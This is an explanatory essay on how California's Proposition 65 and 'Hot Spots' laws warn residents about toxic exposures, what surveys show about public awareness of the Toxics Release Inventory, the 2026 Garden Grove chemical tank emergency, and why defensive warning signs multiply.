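If someone sues a business under the statute, the business must prove that the exposure was below the limit. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, consider this allocation of burdens uniquely favourable to plaintiffs. A gap in the evidence, which helps the defendant in most lawsuits, here hurts a factory that has never worked out how much of a chemical its neighbours breathe. The factory therefore has a reason to find out, and to warn them if it isn't sure.

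A business can ask OEHHA for a "safe use determination", a finding that its exposures are too low to need a warning. The finding protects the business against lawsuits.

### Who enforces it

The attorney general, local prosecutors, and private citizens and groups can sue a business that fails to warn. Courts can impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per day for each violation. Polsky explains that one day of factory emissions might count as one violation, while each sale of a consumer product might count as a separate one.

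A private enforcer who wins keeps a quarter of the penalty, and OEHHA receives the rest. If a factory failed to warn its neighbours for 100 days, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 and the enforcer's share $62,500, though courts often have reason to set a lower one.

The environmental group in *Steel Co.* had no such stake, and the manufacturer's late filings were enough to defeat the group's case. Under Proposition 65, a business that puts up a sign after someone complains can generally still owe a penalty for the days without one.

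Private enforcers face some checks. They must give 60 days' notice to the business, the attorney general and other prosecutors, and any of these prosecutors can take over the case. They must also send the attorney general a certificate of merit with expert evidence that the violation occurred. Polsky recalls that her former office told plaintiffs many times that a proposed case lacked merit, and that they typically dropped it. The attorney general can also object to settlements that do little for the public.

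Critics call these enforcers bounty hunters, but the attorney general's office considers them necessary because public agencies don't have the staff to police so many businesses. Polsky and Schwarzman cite a 2017 count of more than 5,000 enforcement suits and 22,000 notices of intent to sue from these enforcers.

### Customers, workers and everyone else

The California Code of Regulations' *Clear and Reasonable Warnings* sorts exposures into three types. A consumer product exposure comes from buying, storing, consuming or using a product, and an occupational exposure happens to an employee at work. Any other exposure is environmental, whether through air, water, soil or contact with an object. The environmental category covers most non-users. Because it includes all remaining exposures, a business can't avoid the duty to warn people such as joggers or visiting relatives just because the rules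 don't mention them.

Customers usually get the warning on a label, a shelf sign or a web page. Employers can meet the duty to warn workers by following existing workplace rules on hazardous chemicals, which also require training and labelling. A furniture factory that used formaldehyde might have to label its tables, train its staff and notify nearby residents about the same chemical.

A business can write its own warning, but if it uses the state's wording and methods, the law treats the warning as clear and reasonable. This "safe harbour" gives most businesses a strong reason to copy the official text. They may add to it only to identify the source of the exposure or explain how to avoid or reduce it. A factory using this text therefore doesn't have to disclose how large the risk is, and can't add a statement that it is slight.

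### Warning a neighbourhood

For an environmental exposure, the regulations offer three methods, and a business needs to use only one:

- **Signs.** For a building, or an outdoor space with clearly defined entrances, the business can post a sign at every public entrance. The type must be at least 72-point, about an inch high, and the sign must use any other language that appears on signs in the area as well as English.
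- **Delivered notices.** The business can send a notice to each occupant of the affected area by post, electronically or in some other way. It must do this at least every three months and include a map of the area. It must write in English and in any other language it ordinarily uses with the public.
- **Newspaper notices.** The business can publish a warning in the main or local news section of the area's largest newspaper, at least every three months. The warning must fill at least a quarter of a page, include a map, and appear in the online edition if there is one. If a newspaper in another language circulates in the area, the business must publish there too, in that language.

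With each method, the business must name at least one source of the exposure. These rules took effect in August 2018, and OEHHA's 2026 draft would only correct a citation in the section on methods.

A residential district has no entrance where a factory could post a sign, so in practice the factory has to either send notices to homes or publish one in a newspaper. The newspaper is probably cheaper if thousands of people live in the affected area, but it reaches only those who read it. The regulations state that a business does not have to warn each exposed person separately, and they do not require it to check whether anyone saw the notice.

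Section 25605 of the California Code of Regulations sets the standard wording. Next to a warning triangle and the word "WARNING", the notice must name one or more chemicals, the type of harm and the source, and give the address of a state website. It begins "Entering this area can expose you to", which is poorly suited to people who already live there.

The notice need not state how much of the chemical a resident is breathing or how likely it is to harm her. A household just over the limit would get the same wording as one at fifty times the limit. For oil refineries and similar sites, the regulations provide a standard paragraph that names toluene and benzene and lists the kinds of places where exposure can happen, from oil fields to tank trucks. Residents near two refineries could receive this same paragraph with different maps.

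Even so, the quarterly notice is a big improvement on the yearly EPCRA notice, which doesn't have to name any plant or chemical. Californians who read the quarterly one learn what they are breathing, where it comes from and whether they live in the affected area.

### A parking garage

Suppose a company with 40 employees runs an enclosed garage under a block of flats. Vehicle exhaust contains listed chemicals, and the company knows that people drive in the garage. It could measure the air and prepare to prove in court that the exposure is below the limits, but putting up signs is much cheaper.

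Section 25607.20 of the California Code of Regulations requires a sign 20 inches square, in 72-point type, at each public entrance. People must be able to read it before they go in. Section 25607.21 sets the wording, which warns that breathing the air can expose people to carbon monoxide and engine exhaust and includes an instruction not to stay longer than necessary.

The sign gives a web address that leads to OEHHA's *Why am I being warned about potential exposure to chemicals*, which adds that people should avoid standing next to running engines because carbon monoxide can build up very quickly in an enclosed space. This advice is useful, but few drivers are likely to look it up while waiting at the barrier.

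The sign warns everyone who walks or drives in, including passengers and a teenager taking a short cut. Workplace rules govern the warning to the attendant, who breathes the air all day. The sign covers only exposures inside the garage, so if exhaust seeped into a flat upstairs at a level that required a warning, the company would have to warn the tenant another way, such as by sending her a notice every three months. If the company had nine employees instead of 40, it would not have to warn any of these people about the same exhaust.

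Polsky's reaction to an older garage sign was "What should I do? Not park here?" The current wording adds an instruction to leave promptly, though most drivers were presumably going to do that anyway.

### The "Hot Spots" letter

In 1987 California passed a second law, the Air Toxics "Hot Spots" Information and Assessment Act, under which a regulator reviews an estimate of the risk and decides whether the neighbours must hear about it. Under Proposition 65, a business makes that decision itself and may face a lawsuit if it gets it wrong.

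Under sections 44360 to 44362 of the California Health and Safety Code, a facility's operator must notify "all exposed persons" of the results of its health risk assessment if the local air district judges that the assessment shows a significant health risk. The district first ranks facilities by how much they emit, how toxic the emissions are, and how close they are to places such as homes, schools and hospitals. Each high-priority facility then writes an assessment. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) comments on it, and the district approves it or sends it back for revision.

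A family could wait about 18 months after the ranking for a letter, even if everyone met the deadlines. The statute allows 150 days to write the assessment and a year to approve it, and South Coast AQMD, the air district for the Los Angeles area, allows another 30 days to send the letters. The letter would describe emissions from an earlier year.

Each air district sets its own risk level for public notice, according to the California Air Resources Board's *"Hot Spots" Public Notification*. South Coast AQMD's *Public Notification Procedures for Facilities* (2020) requires notice if the estimated cancer risk for the most exposed person is at least 10 in a million. San Joaquin Valley Air Pollution Control District's *Air Toxics Program* and Santa Barbara County Air Pollution Control District's *AB 2588 Air Toxics "Hot Spots" Program* use the same figure.

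Ten in a million equals one in 100,000, the cancer risk level in Proposition 65, but a facility can exceed one level without exceeding the other. South Coast adds up the risk from all the toxic pollutants a facility emits, while Proposition 65 treats each chemical separately. South Coast also bases its estimate for residents on 30 years of continuous exposure rather than 70. The letter does not replace a Proposition 65 warning, so some facilities have to provide both.

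For harms other than cancer, the districts use a hazard index:

HI = C₁/R₁ + C₂/R₂ + …

Each C is the estimated concentration of a chemical, and each R is the reference level below which the state expects no harm. The sum covers all the chemicals that affect the same organ. South Coast requires notice if the index reaches 1. For example, a plant might emit two lung irritants, with estimated concentrations of 0.6 and 0.7 times their reference levels. Neither alone would require a letter, but together they give an index of 1.3, so the plant would have to send one. A facility must also notify people if it exceeds certain limits for lead in the air.

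Since a 1992 amendment, facilities that pose a significant risk must reduce it as well as disclose it. In South Coast's area, the neighbours of a facility with a high risk continue to hear from it while it carries out its plan:

| Estimated cancer risk | Hazard index | What the neighbours get |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million or more | 1 or more | A letter and a public meeting after the district approves the assessment |
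| 25 in a million or more | 3 or more | Another letter each year until the risk falls below this level |
| 100 in a million or more | 5 or more | Another letter and a public meeting each year |

The district writes the main notice, and the facility pays to have it delivered to every home and workplace in the affected area. Parents of children at schools there must receive it too, even if they live elsewhere. It goes out in an envelope with the district's return address, and the facility must send proof that the letters were distributed. The district can require translations, generally into languages that more than a tenth of people in a census tract speak.

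South Coast's sample letter is much more informative than a Proposition 65 notice. It has spaces for the facility's name, the main pollutants and their possible health effects, and the highest estimated cancer risk for people living nearby. It also gives an estimate of how many extra cancers the emissions could cause, and a map shows where the risk exceeds 10 in a million. Other parts explain how the district calculated the risk, what the facility must do to reduce it, where to read the full assessment and how to attend the public meeting.

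For context, the sample also gives the estimated cancer risk from all toxic air pollution in the region, which is about 900 in a million. A resident who learns that a factory adds 12 in a million can see that traffic and other sources probably matter more to her health, although she may reasonably object to the added risk.

The facility can enclose its own letter about its business and its efforts to cut emissions, but the district must approve it. The letter may not trivialise the risk or suggest that the method exaggerates it. This rule prevents the kind of reassurance Union Carbide's physician gave the hospitals in 1985, but it also stops a facility from fairly criticising the method to the people reading the results.

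The risk estimates depend heavily on the method. In 2015 OEHHA revised its guidance to take better account of children's sensitivity to pollution, which made the estimates about 3.7 times higher, according to the sample letter to residents. A factory whose estimated risk had been 3 in a million could therefore exceed the notification level without increasing its emissions.

South Coast responded to this with a voluntary programme. A facility that joins must promise to bring its risk below the notification level. In return, the district lists the facility on its website and in an annual report instead of requiring a letter to each household. The neighbours should get cleaner air, but they have to look up the notice themselves.

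### Notice in Vernon

The best-known "Hot Spots" case concerns Exide Technologies, which recycled car batteries in Vernon, an industrial city near Los Angeles. In March 2013 the district announced that the plant's emissions were endangering as many as 110,000 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Battery recycling plant in Vernon ordered to cut emissions*, Exide's assessment showed that the plant posed a higher cancer risk, to more residents, than any of the more than 450 other facilities the district regulated. The district ordered the company to reduce its emissions and hold public meetings.

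The South Coast AQMD (2013) notice listed six morning, afternoon and evening sessions over two days. It included a Spanish text with instructions for businesses to post the notice where their employees were most likely to read it.

Many people came to the first day of meetings, and it was emotional. The Los Angeles Times' *Exide plant workers and Vernon-area residents square off at meeting* (2013) describes frightened residents facing workers who were worried about the plant. By then the state's toxic substances regulator had suspended operations there, after the newspaper published articles about the plant's arsenic emissions. Residents could have come because of the letter, the articles or the suspension, so the turnout does not show how much the letter achieved by itself. It also does not show how people respond to an ordinary letter about a risk just above 10 in a million.

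Residents were still angry a year later. *Angry residents confront state officials over Exide plant* (2014), a news report that a campaign group republished, describes a meeting where many of them begged regulators to close the plant. Officials had advised families to wash their children's hands, and Teresa Solario, who lived in nearby Maywood, asked, "You're telling us to wash the children's hands, and that's enough?"

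## Do the people warned learn anything from the notice?

People seem to learn very little from notices they have to look up. They do better when someone tells them directly what to do, though the evidence for that comes mainly from emergencies. Most hazards never get the publicity that Exide did, so it matters what a notice can achieve on its own.

A study can measure four things. Suppose a refinery mails a notice about benzene to nearby homes every three months. A researcher could ask a resident whether she knows the notice exists (awareness) and what it means (comprehension). The researcher could also ask how likely she thinks the benzene is to make her ill, compare her answer with an official estimate, and find out whether she has done anything about it.

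Success on one of these measures doesn't guarantee success on the others. A resident might repeat the notice word for word and still think the risk is a hundred times larger than it is. If a better notice corrected her, she would worry less and probably do less, so a study that finds no action doesn't necessarily show that the notice failed. People can also act sensibly without understanding much. A driver who follows a sign and leaves a garage promptly is safer even if he doesn't know what carbon monoxide does.

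### Who has heard of the Toxics Release Inventory?

By the early 2000s, the TRI had been public for more than a decade. *TRI to Communicate* (Atlas 2007) reports on a survey that followed 1,292 people in two counties through three rounds of questions. Very few mentioned the TRI unprompted or recognised it when an interviewer named it. When asked to name local facilities that used hazardous chemicals, only a "minuscule" share could name one listed in the TRI.

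Atlas also found that respondents did not recognise most of the local facilities in the TRI, or know whether they used hazardous chemicals. People can learn that a nearby factory uses solvents without having heard of the federal database, but most had not. Of the few who did know about TRI data, very few had got it from the sources Congress intended.

The EPA funded the research. The project's progress report, Vasu, Atlas and Dimock's *Evaluating the Dissemination and Impact of Toxics Release Inventory Data* (2001), places the survey in Baltimore, Maryland, and Wake County, North Carolina. It lists 600 respondents, less than half the figure in the later article, possibly because the researchers wanted about 600 people in each place. Even 600 in total would be enough to show that awareness was very low.

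The researchers also tested what happens when people are sent the data instead of having to look it up. After the second round of the survey, they randomly divided the respondents into three groups and mailed each group the 1999 figures for local facilities in a different format. Many did not read the figures, and Atlas reports that virtually nobody took any action. These people had already answered two rounds of questions on the subject, so they had more reason than most to read what they were sent.

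This is fairly strong evidence that mailing TRI data to households would not lead many of them to campaign. It is weaker evidence that doing nothing was a mistake, because the figures described emissions from about two years earlier and the risk to many households may have been too small to justify any effort. The mailing also concerned reported releases rather than a possible disaster, so we can't infer from it how people would respond to a leaflet about the risk of an explosion.

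In the project's final report, which has the same title, Vasu and Dimock describe two kinds of people who did know about the TRI or its facilities. Some cared a great deal about the environment and sought information from many sources, and others had come across a facility through personal experience. The researchers had expected their sample to be better informed than most people because of its social background and because participants lived near the facilities.

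Vasu and Dimock point out that a few per cent of several hundred thousand residents is still thousands of people. If 2% of a county of 500,000 pressed a factory to cut its emissions, its managers would hear from 10,000 people. All the journalists the researchers interviewed also knew about the TRI and used it both in stories and as background. Low public awareness therefore doesn't settle whether the database reduces pollution, though it does rule out the simplest account of how it might, in which most residents read the figures and respond.

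### New York, ten years later

By 2012 the TRI had a website with maps and search tools, which should have made it easier to find. The EPA asked a group of master's students at Cornell University to find out who used it. Cunneen, Majani and colleagues (2012) added questions to a statewide poll and then interviewed people in and around Binghamton, Syracuse and Ithaca for *Public Awareness and Use of the Toxics Release Inventory*.

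About 15% of people polled in New York State knew about the TRI. Of these, 20% had visited the website, and half of the visitors had used the database. So about 3% of everyone polled had visited the site and 1.5% had used the data.

The 15% awareness figure is higher than Atlas's results would suggest. Awareness may have grown, or New Yorkers may know more than people in Baltimore. But people can easily tell a pollster they have heard of a government programme when they haven't, so I would treat the usage figure as more informative.

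The interviews were less systematic, because the students asked each person to suggest others to interview. In Broome County, which includes Binghamton, the students approached public administrators, professors, environmental campaigners and other people who might be expected to use the database, but very few had heard of it.

One man could describe in detail how IBM had spilled solvents in nearby Endicott in 1979, and how the vapour later rose into homes and other buildings. He had learned this without the TRI, which he did not know about. It held data on IBM's more recent releases in the same county, which he would probably have wanted.

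The students thought competition for attention was part of the explanation. Much of Broome County was then arguing about hydraulic fracturing for natural gas, and people can only care about so many problems at once. If so, a better website would help those who already wanted the data but would not attract many new readers.

### What house prices can and cannot show

Evidence from house prices seems to contradict these surveys. Asadoorian (2001), in *The toxics release inventory*, used statistical models and found that the price of a house depends on how close it is to a TRI site, and that buyers distinguish to some extent between more and less serious sites. He concluded that people are aware of and concerned about the sites nearest their homes.

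House prices are in one way better evidence than surveys, because buyers are spending their own money and so have a reason to pay attention. But a buyer can notice a chimney, a smell or a line of tanker lorries without having heard of the TRI, and she may object to the noise rather than the chemicals. Plants that look or smell worse may also report larger releases, so prices could be lower near plants with larger reported releases even if buyers had never seen the figures.

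The two results are compatible. Atlas asked people about facilities across a county, most of which would have been miles from their homes, while house prices near a plant depend on people considering living beside it. Asadoorian's result is good evidence that people notice some nearby industrial sites. To show that they learn from the disclosures, a researcher would need to separate the effect of the database from the effect of what people could see for themselves.

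### Preferring a warning and understanding it

California had a chance to test comprehension more directly when it rewrote its Proposition 65 warnings. In January 2015, the state agency OEHHA proposed replacing the old standard warning with wording close to the current text, which names a chemical and gives a web address. Many of the 61 written comments questioned whether the new text would work any better.

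After more than 25 years of Proposition 65 warnings, OEHHA had only anecdotal evidence on whether they informed anybody, so it commissioned a survey. The UC Davis Extension Collaboration Center's *Proposition 65 Clear and Reasonable Warning Regulations Study* (2015) presents the results.

Four interviewers visited 19 offices of the Department of Motor Vehicles, where people could fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Between 6 and 25 August 2015 they collected 1,527 responses, in English or Spanish, from a group that broadly resembled the state's population. Each person saw an old and a new warning side by side and chose the more helpful one. The eight pairs included warnings for parking garages, furniture, fast food and petroleum products.

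Over 75% chose the new warning. In a separate comparison, 66% preferred a warning that named the chemicals to one that mentioned chemicals in general. Of those who wanted the names, almost three-quarters preferred them on their own line. Few people said the names confused or scared them, and the most common reaction was feeling better able to make an informed choice.

These results clearly show what people like, but the survey's stated purpose was to find out which warning communicated more clearly. The researchers "defined" effectiveness as helpfulness, and respondents did not have to show that they understood either version.

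The answers about chemical names illustrate the difference. People's familiarity with chemicals such as lead and mercury was unrelated to whether they wanted to see the names. Someone who had never heard of toluene might reasonably want its name so he could look it up. But until he did, he would know no more about his risk than if the sign had just said "chemicals", even though he felt better informed.

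Petroleum products were the exception, since one of the study's two statistical tests found no clear preference for the names. This topic is the closest to the standard refinery paragraph that some Californians receive at home. The survey did not include a notice mailed to residents, so it is hard to know how far any of its results apply to such notices.

The question about the website has a similar weakness. Over half of the respondents said they were very or somewhat likely to visit it if they wanted more information. This leaves out the hard part, which is getting people to want more information. People may also act differently at a garage barrier than they predict in a waiting room.

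A test of whether people understand a warning needs questions with right answers. Researchers could show half the participants the old garage sign and half the new one, take the sign away, and ask what the danger was and how to reduce it. They could also ask how the risk of parking there for five minutes compares with the risk of working there all day. To measure behaviour, they could time how long drivers stay in the garage with each sign.

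Even someone who understood every word of the standard notice could not answer test questions about the size of the risk, because the text omits it. Better typography would not fix this, though it can help people find out that a hazard exists.

### Garden Grove, May 2026

A chemical emergency in greater Los Angeles in May 2026 showed how little people can know about a plant near their homes. On 21 May, a tank began to overheat at a GKN Aerospace plant in Garden Grove, where the company makes cockpit windows for military aircraft. The tank held 6,000 to 7,000 gallons of methyl methacrylate, a toxic and highly flammable liquid used to make plastics. The plant normally kept the liquid at 50°F, but a valve in the cooling system had failed, according to the Associated Press' *California chemical tank threat not over yet for 16,000 people*.

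Once methyl methacrylate gets hot enough, it can react with itself and produce more heat. Firefighters could not inject a chemical to stop the reaction because the methyl methacrylate had gummed up the valves. They sprayed the tank with water instead, and more than 50,000 people had to leave their homes. The tank then cracked by chance, which relieved the pressure and prevented an explosion.

Ruben and Nancy Delgado had lived 100 yards from the tanks since the early 1980s but had never given much thought to the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How do we know this won't happen again?* (2026).

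Officials had information that the Delgados lacked. CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, found that the county held a business plan from GKN listing the chemicals on the site. The county had no risk management plan, because methyl methacrylate is not on the federal list or the list for California's equivalent programme, so neighbours had no official worst-case distance to look up.

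The federal government also had a record of how much the plant stored. CalMatters (2026) later reviewed EPA data for 2024 and found that GKN had reported between 100,000 and just under a million pounds of the chemical. Three other California facilities had each reported between one and ten million pounds.

Jane Williams, who runs the campaign group California Communities Against Toxics, told CalMatters that neighbours cannot go and see what chemicals a plant stores. This is probably too strong as a statement of law, because EPCRA lets residents request a plant's inventory, and GKN's reported stock was at least ten times the usual threshold. But Williams was right from a neighbour's point of view, since a neighbour would have needed to suspect the plant before asking about it.

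If Nancy Delgado had found the federal figure, she would have seen a range whose top is almost ten times its bottom, and a total for the site that doesn't show how much is in any one tank. At Plaskolite West in Compton, for example, the reported total was over a million pounds, but a company executive told CalMatters that the tanks hold no more than 20,000 pounds and that the rest is in rail cars. She also couldn't have learned from a quantity that the liquid had to stay cold.

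GKN's record with the air regulator would not have helped much either. In 2024 the company agreed to pay more than $900,000 to settle 14 alleged violations, without admitting liability. The allegations included missing emissions records and equipment without permits, and the regulator said that none involved the tank. CBS News' *Garden Grove residents demand city close GKN Aerospace facility after chemical leak* reports that one resident, Kevin Nguyen, looked up the violations after the emergency and thought they showed that the company was irresponsible. That may be a fair inference, but someone who read the same file before the emergency would have worried about paint fumes and paperwork rather than the tank.

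Environmental campaigners were surprised too, and few had heard of methyl methacrylate. Cynthia Babich, who directs a community group in the Los Angeles area, said she had no idea that a facility handling it was so close to residents. This is a problem for relying on intermediaries to read the disclosures for everyone else, since they also have to choose which chemicals to follow.

Some people in the area did know the chemical. Garden Grove is part of Little Saigon, and Vietnamese manicurists had spent years campaigning against methyl methacrylate because it harmed their lungs, skin and eyes. California banned it from nail salons in 2015. But the manicurists could not have learned from its effects on their health that a tank a few miles away held thousands of gallons of it, or that it could explode.

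### How people responded to the order to leave

The evacuation order reached people who had never asked about the plant, and most of them obeyed it. Early in the emergency, the police chief estimated that about 40,000 people lived in the evacuation zone and that about 15% were refusing to leave, according to ARY News' *Garden Grove chemical accident* (2026). The estimate is rough, but it suggests that about 85% had left or were willing to, whereas almost no one acted after the TRI mailing in Baltimore and Wake County.

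Much of this difference must come from the situation, since an explosion that might happen tonight is a better reason to act than last year's emissions, and police officers are harder to ignore than a mailed notice. Still, people protected themselves with almost no knowledge of the chemical, because experts had already judged the risk and turned that judgment into an instruction.

Henry Nguyen, a mechanic, spent the first two nights of the evacuation in a car with his family and later pitched a tent near a shelter. Days into it, he slipped back into his house, which he said was full of fumes, to rescue a dog, a cat and a fish. He had acted on the warning, but then he took a risk it was supposed to prevent. Advice on what to do with pets might have protected him better than more information about methyl methacrylate.

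People found it much harder to judge when they were safe again. Officials said air monitors showed normal levels, while residents reported nosebleeds, itching and a putrid smell indoors. Isabel Mendez, who had developed a rash and a sore throat, told the Associated Press she did not trust the assurances. Nancy Delgado wanted to know what the family had breathed before the monitoring began.

The Los Angeles Times' *Do you live near a hazardous industrial site in L.A. County?* (2026) reports that health officials at first claimed there was no leak, but later told reporters they did not dispute statements that the tank had released vapour on 21 May. The reversal doesn't prove that anyone's symptoms came from the tank, and the later readings may well have been accurate. But residents without instruments have to judge the risk largely by deciding whom to believe, and the officials had made that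 harder.

### Maps after the event

The same article reports that on 5 June, about two weeks after the tank overheated, Los Angeles County released an online map of some 1,300 industrial facilities and more than 6,000 oil wells. California already had a similar tool that covers tens of thousands of sites and lists each one's violations and the programmes that regulate it (CBS News, *Want to know if you live near a business regulated by CalEPA?*). By September, Irvine, also in Orange County, was considering whether to track where local businesses handled hazardous materials (Biesiada, 2026, *Irvine Looks to Track Where Hazardous Materials are Handled in Town*).

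These maps inform only people who look at them, so they are probably most useful just after an accident, when many people want to look. That interest is unlikely to last. Someone who moves to Compton in 2030 will not remember the Garden Grove tank, and a map can't prompt her to open it.

The Los Angeles Times' *Garden Grove crisis exposes Southern California's hidden industrial risks* (2026) makes the related point that much of the responsibility for managing these risks now falls to individuals with look-up tools. Seth Shonkoff, who directs the research institute PSE Healthy Energy, argues that it should fall on the facilities and their regulators instead. I find this persuasive for a case like the Delgados'. They could not have repaired the valve, and moving house because a facility appears on a map is expensive.

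In February 2026, the EPA proposed revising the federal accident rules, including those on making information available and notifying the community. But the rules apply only to plants with listed chemicals, so neither the existing nor the proposed version would have covered GKN's tank.

Plants outside these programmes may not have to take part in community planning or drills, but some do so anyway. Rohm & Haas in Hayward and Arkema in Torrance, which also store methyl methacrylate, told CalMatters that they hold regular drills with local emergency responders. These drills should help the firefighters, but even after years of them, nearby residents might not know which road to take in an evacuation.

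### What people could use

Vasu and Dimock's project included two focus groups, which give some idea of what residents want from information about long-term pollution. The researchers handed out printed pages from three websites, including the EPA's. Participants most wanted to find their own neighbourhood and compare it with other places, and many said the data was useless otherwise. The words "hazardous" and "toxic" confused them, because they wanted to know "compared to what".

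The "Hot Spots" letter in the Los Angeles area comes closest to meeting this request, because it has a map and compares the factory's cancer risk with the region's. A resident who reads it has a reasonable chance of judging the risk more accurately. The quarterly Proposition 65 notice gives her nothing to compare the risk with.

The people who most need to be told about a notice available only on request are the least able to explain how to reach them. Participants struggled to say how anyone could get them to look at such a website, and they could not agree on any medium that would work.

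The people the Cornell students interviewed in Broome County wanted to know what the chemicals did to people's health, and found the choice of tools on the TRI website intimidating. Even an accurate table of emissions may leave readers unsure what to do. The students thought that users also needed to know what the EPA expected them to do with the data, and recommended listing people to contact, such as regulators, journalists and local environmental groups.

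In an emergency, residents don't need most of this. They need to know whether the warning applies to their address, what to do and how soon. The Garden Grove order gave them that information, whereas the TRI mailing had no comparable instruction. Nobody can issue such an order for slow pollution, because reasonable people will disagree about whether a small added cancer risk is worth an evening at a public meeting. Residents then have to rely more on the comparison to decide, and many will read it and sensibly do nothing.

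A very short leaflet could have told the Delgados what they needed to know: that the plant behind their house had a tank that must stay cold, that they would have to leave if the cooling failed, how the county would alert them, and which way to go. It didn't need to name the chemical. The accident-prevention rules did not require anyone to send such a leaflet, though the Delgados might have thrown it away, as many people ignored the TRI mailing. CBS News' *Orange County residents demand answers from GKN Aerospace* reports that the family of another resident, Frank Aguirre, now keeps the car packed.

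## Why do warning laws produce too many warnings?

The Delgados lived beside a dangerous tank for decades without any notice, but Californians complain of too many warnings under Proposition 65, whose signs appear at garages, hotels, fast-food counters and the entrance to Disneyland. Critics call this overwarning, meaning that businesses warn of so many slight or absent risks that the warnings no longer help people pick out the serious ones. It happens mainly because a business can be sued for leaving out a warning but usually faces no penalty for posting a needless one.

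### Warning as insurance

The Los Angeles Times investigation *You see the warnings everywhere. But does Prop. 65 really protect you?* found that companies in every consumer sector routinely add warnings without testing. One was Vermont Soap, which makes a lemongrass soap. In 2015 California listed beta-myrcene, a compound found in carrots, hops and lemongrass, because male rats force-fed large amounts of it developed kidney tumours. The company's founder, Larry Plesent, did not think his soap endangered anyone, but he added a warning because he couldn't test everything and didn't want to fight California. Another company, the online shop Tea Haven, attaches a warning to every order it ships to the state because it considers testing each herb for 800 chemicals virtually impossible.

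If an enforcer sued, a firm would have to prove that the exposures it caused were below the legal limit, and even good evidence might not keep it out of court. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California explained in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2025) that a private enforcer can start a case by credibly alleging that a product contains some of a listed chemical, without alleging that the amount is harmful. California argued that firms below the limit were free not to warn, but the court held that the threat of lawsuits in effect compels them to warn anyway. A safe use determination from the state would protect a firm, but the Los Angeles Times found that California had granted only nine in 32 years.

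A dispute over tea shows how expensive selling a product without a warning can be. In 2016 Whitney Leeman, an engineer and frequent private enforcer, accused more than three dozen tea companies of exceeding the lead limit. Nineteen of them went to court together and then settled, agreeing with Leeman on a standard for lead in brewed tea. The attorney general objected that in Leeman's own tests, 15 of the 19 had never exceeded that standard, but a judge approved the deal. It cost the companies $585,000 in legal fees and penalties, an average of about $31,000 each. Leeman's lawyer said he could have shown at trial that tea meeting the standard still exceeded the legal dose, so the companies may still have violated the law.

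Shoppers learned very little from this. None of the companies that settled with Leeman printed a warning on its tea packages, while Tea Haven put warnings on everything it sold. A pregnant customer who relied on the warnings would have avoided Tea Haven without any evidence that its tea contained more lead than the others'.

### When a needless sign pays

Businesses settled 829 Proposition 65 claims in 2018, at the time a record, for a total of $35 million. That is about $42,000 each. Suppose a sign costs $500, and *p* is the chance that a firm without one will face a claim it has to settle. The sign saves money on average if

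*p* × $42,000 > $500

which is true once *p* exceeds about 1.2%. This is the chance over the whole life of the sign. If the sign lasts ten years, a chance of about 0.12% a year is enough. The firm's actual exposures do not appear in the calculation, except to the extent that they affect the chance of a claim.

The figure is rough. The $42,000 excludes a firm's own legal fees, so the true break-even chance may be lower. But one settlement can cover several firms, which raises the break-even chance for each. Seven makers of fishing lures shared a $90,000 settlement, or about $13,000 each, which puts the break-even chance at nearly 4%.

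A warning can also put off customers, which gives sellers some reason to hold back. After Vermont Soap added its warning, one buyer demanded a refund for $7,000 worth of goods, and Plesent paid it. A firm that expected to lose $7,000 in sales on top of the $500 would find the warning worthwhile only if the chance of a claim was at least 18%. A factory that notifies its neighbours has no sales to lose among them, so the main restraint on needless warnings is probably weakest where the readers don't use the product. The factory does have to pay for postage or newspaper space every three months, which would cost far more than a garage sign.

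Claims have become more common and cheaper to settle. According to a 2019 article by the economist Michael Marlow for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, businesses settled an average of 226 claims a year from 2000 to 2013 and 673 a year from 2014 to 2017. The total yearly cost rose from $16.4 million to $27.6 million in 2015 dollars, so the average settlement fell from about $73,000 to $41,000. Unless the number of businesses at risk also grew by about two-thirds, the expected cost per business rose, which gave businesses more reason to post a sign. Lawyers received 67% of the money paid between 2000 and 2017.

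Private enforcers sent more than 30,000 notices of violation between 1988 and the Los Angeles Times investigation. More recent figures for one chemical, acrylamide, suggest that businesses still had reason to worry. The California Chamber of Commerce sued over warnings for acrylamide in food in October 2019. Between then and the ruling in May 2025, enforcers sent 686 notices about the chemical, filed 92 lawsuits and obtained 90 settlements. They sent 120 of those notices in less than ten months, while a temporary ban on new lawsuits was on hold.

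### What the reader loses

A hypothetical city has 1,000 business premises, 20 of which (2%) are seriously hazardous. In one version of the city, businesses put up warning signs selectively, and in the other they do so defensively.

| | Selective signs | Defensive signs |
|---|---|---|
| Seriously hazardous premises with a sign | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Other premises with a sign | 49 of 980 (5%) | 784 of 980 (80%) |
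| Chance that a sign marks a serious hazard | 18 ÷ 67 = 27% | 20 ÷ 804 = 2.5% |

A visitor who sees a selective sign should think the building about 13 times as likely as average to be seriously hazardous. She learns almost nothing from a defensive sign, because the chance was already 2% before she saw it. Defensive signs mark every hazardous building, including two that selective signs miss, but they also mark 735 more harmless ones, so she might sensibly ignore them all.

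In the second city, she would learn more from a missing sign, since all 196 premises without one are free of serious hazards. Californians can't rely on a missing sign, because businesses with fewer than ten employees don't have to warn anyone and some natural carcinogens in food don't count towards the limit.

Each business in the second city saves money by putting up its own sign and loses nothing when that sign makes the important ones harder to notice. Even an honest manager who understood this problem would have little reason to take her sign down.

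### Wolves and puppies

Union Carbide's spokesman worried in 1985 about becoming the boy who cried wolf. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Efficient Warnings, Not “Wolf or Puppy” Warnings*, think such false alarms are rare in government warning systems, but they object that officials give the same warning for large risks (wolves) and small ones (puppies). The small risks are real, but people who hear the same warning every day for both will stop listening. They point out that smoking carries a cancer risk more than 10,000 times as high as the level at which Proposition 65 requires a warning.

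They judge a warning by adding up its effects on everyone who sees it:

T = B_N m₁ + W_N m₂ + B_P m₃ + W_P m₄

T is the total benefit. The four numbers of people, m₁ to m₄, are:

- m₁, those who would be better off without the product and give it up
- m₂, those who would be better off without it but carry on
- m₃, those who would be better off keeping it but give it up
- m₄, those who would be better off keeping it and do.

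Each B is the average gain or loss from giving the product up, and each W is the worry that a warning causes people who keep using it. Only the first term is positive. A warning therefore does the most good if it changes the behaviour of people who would gain from giving the product up and has no effect on anyone else.

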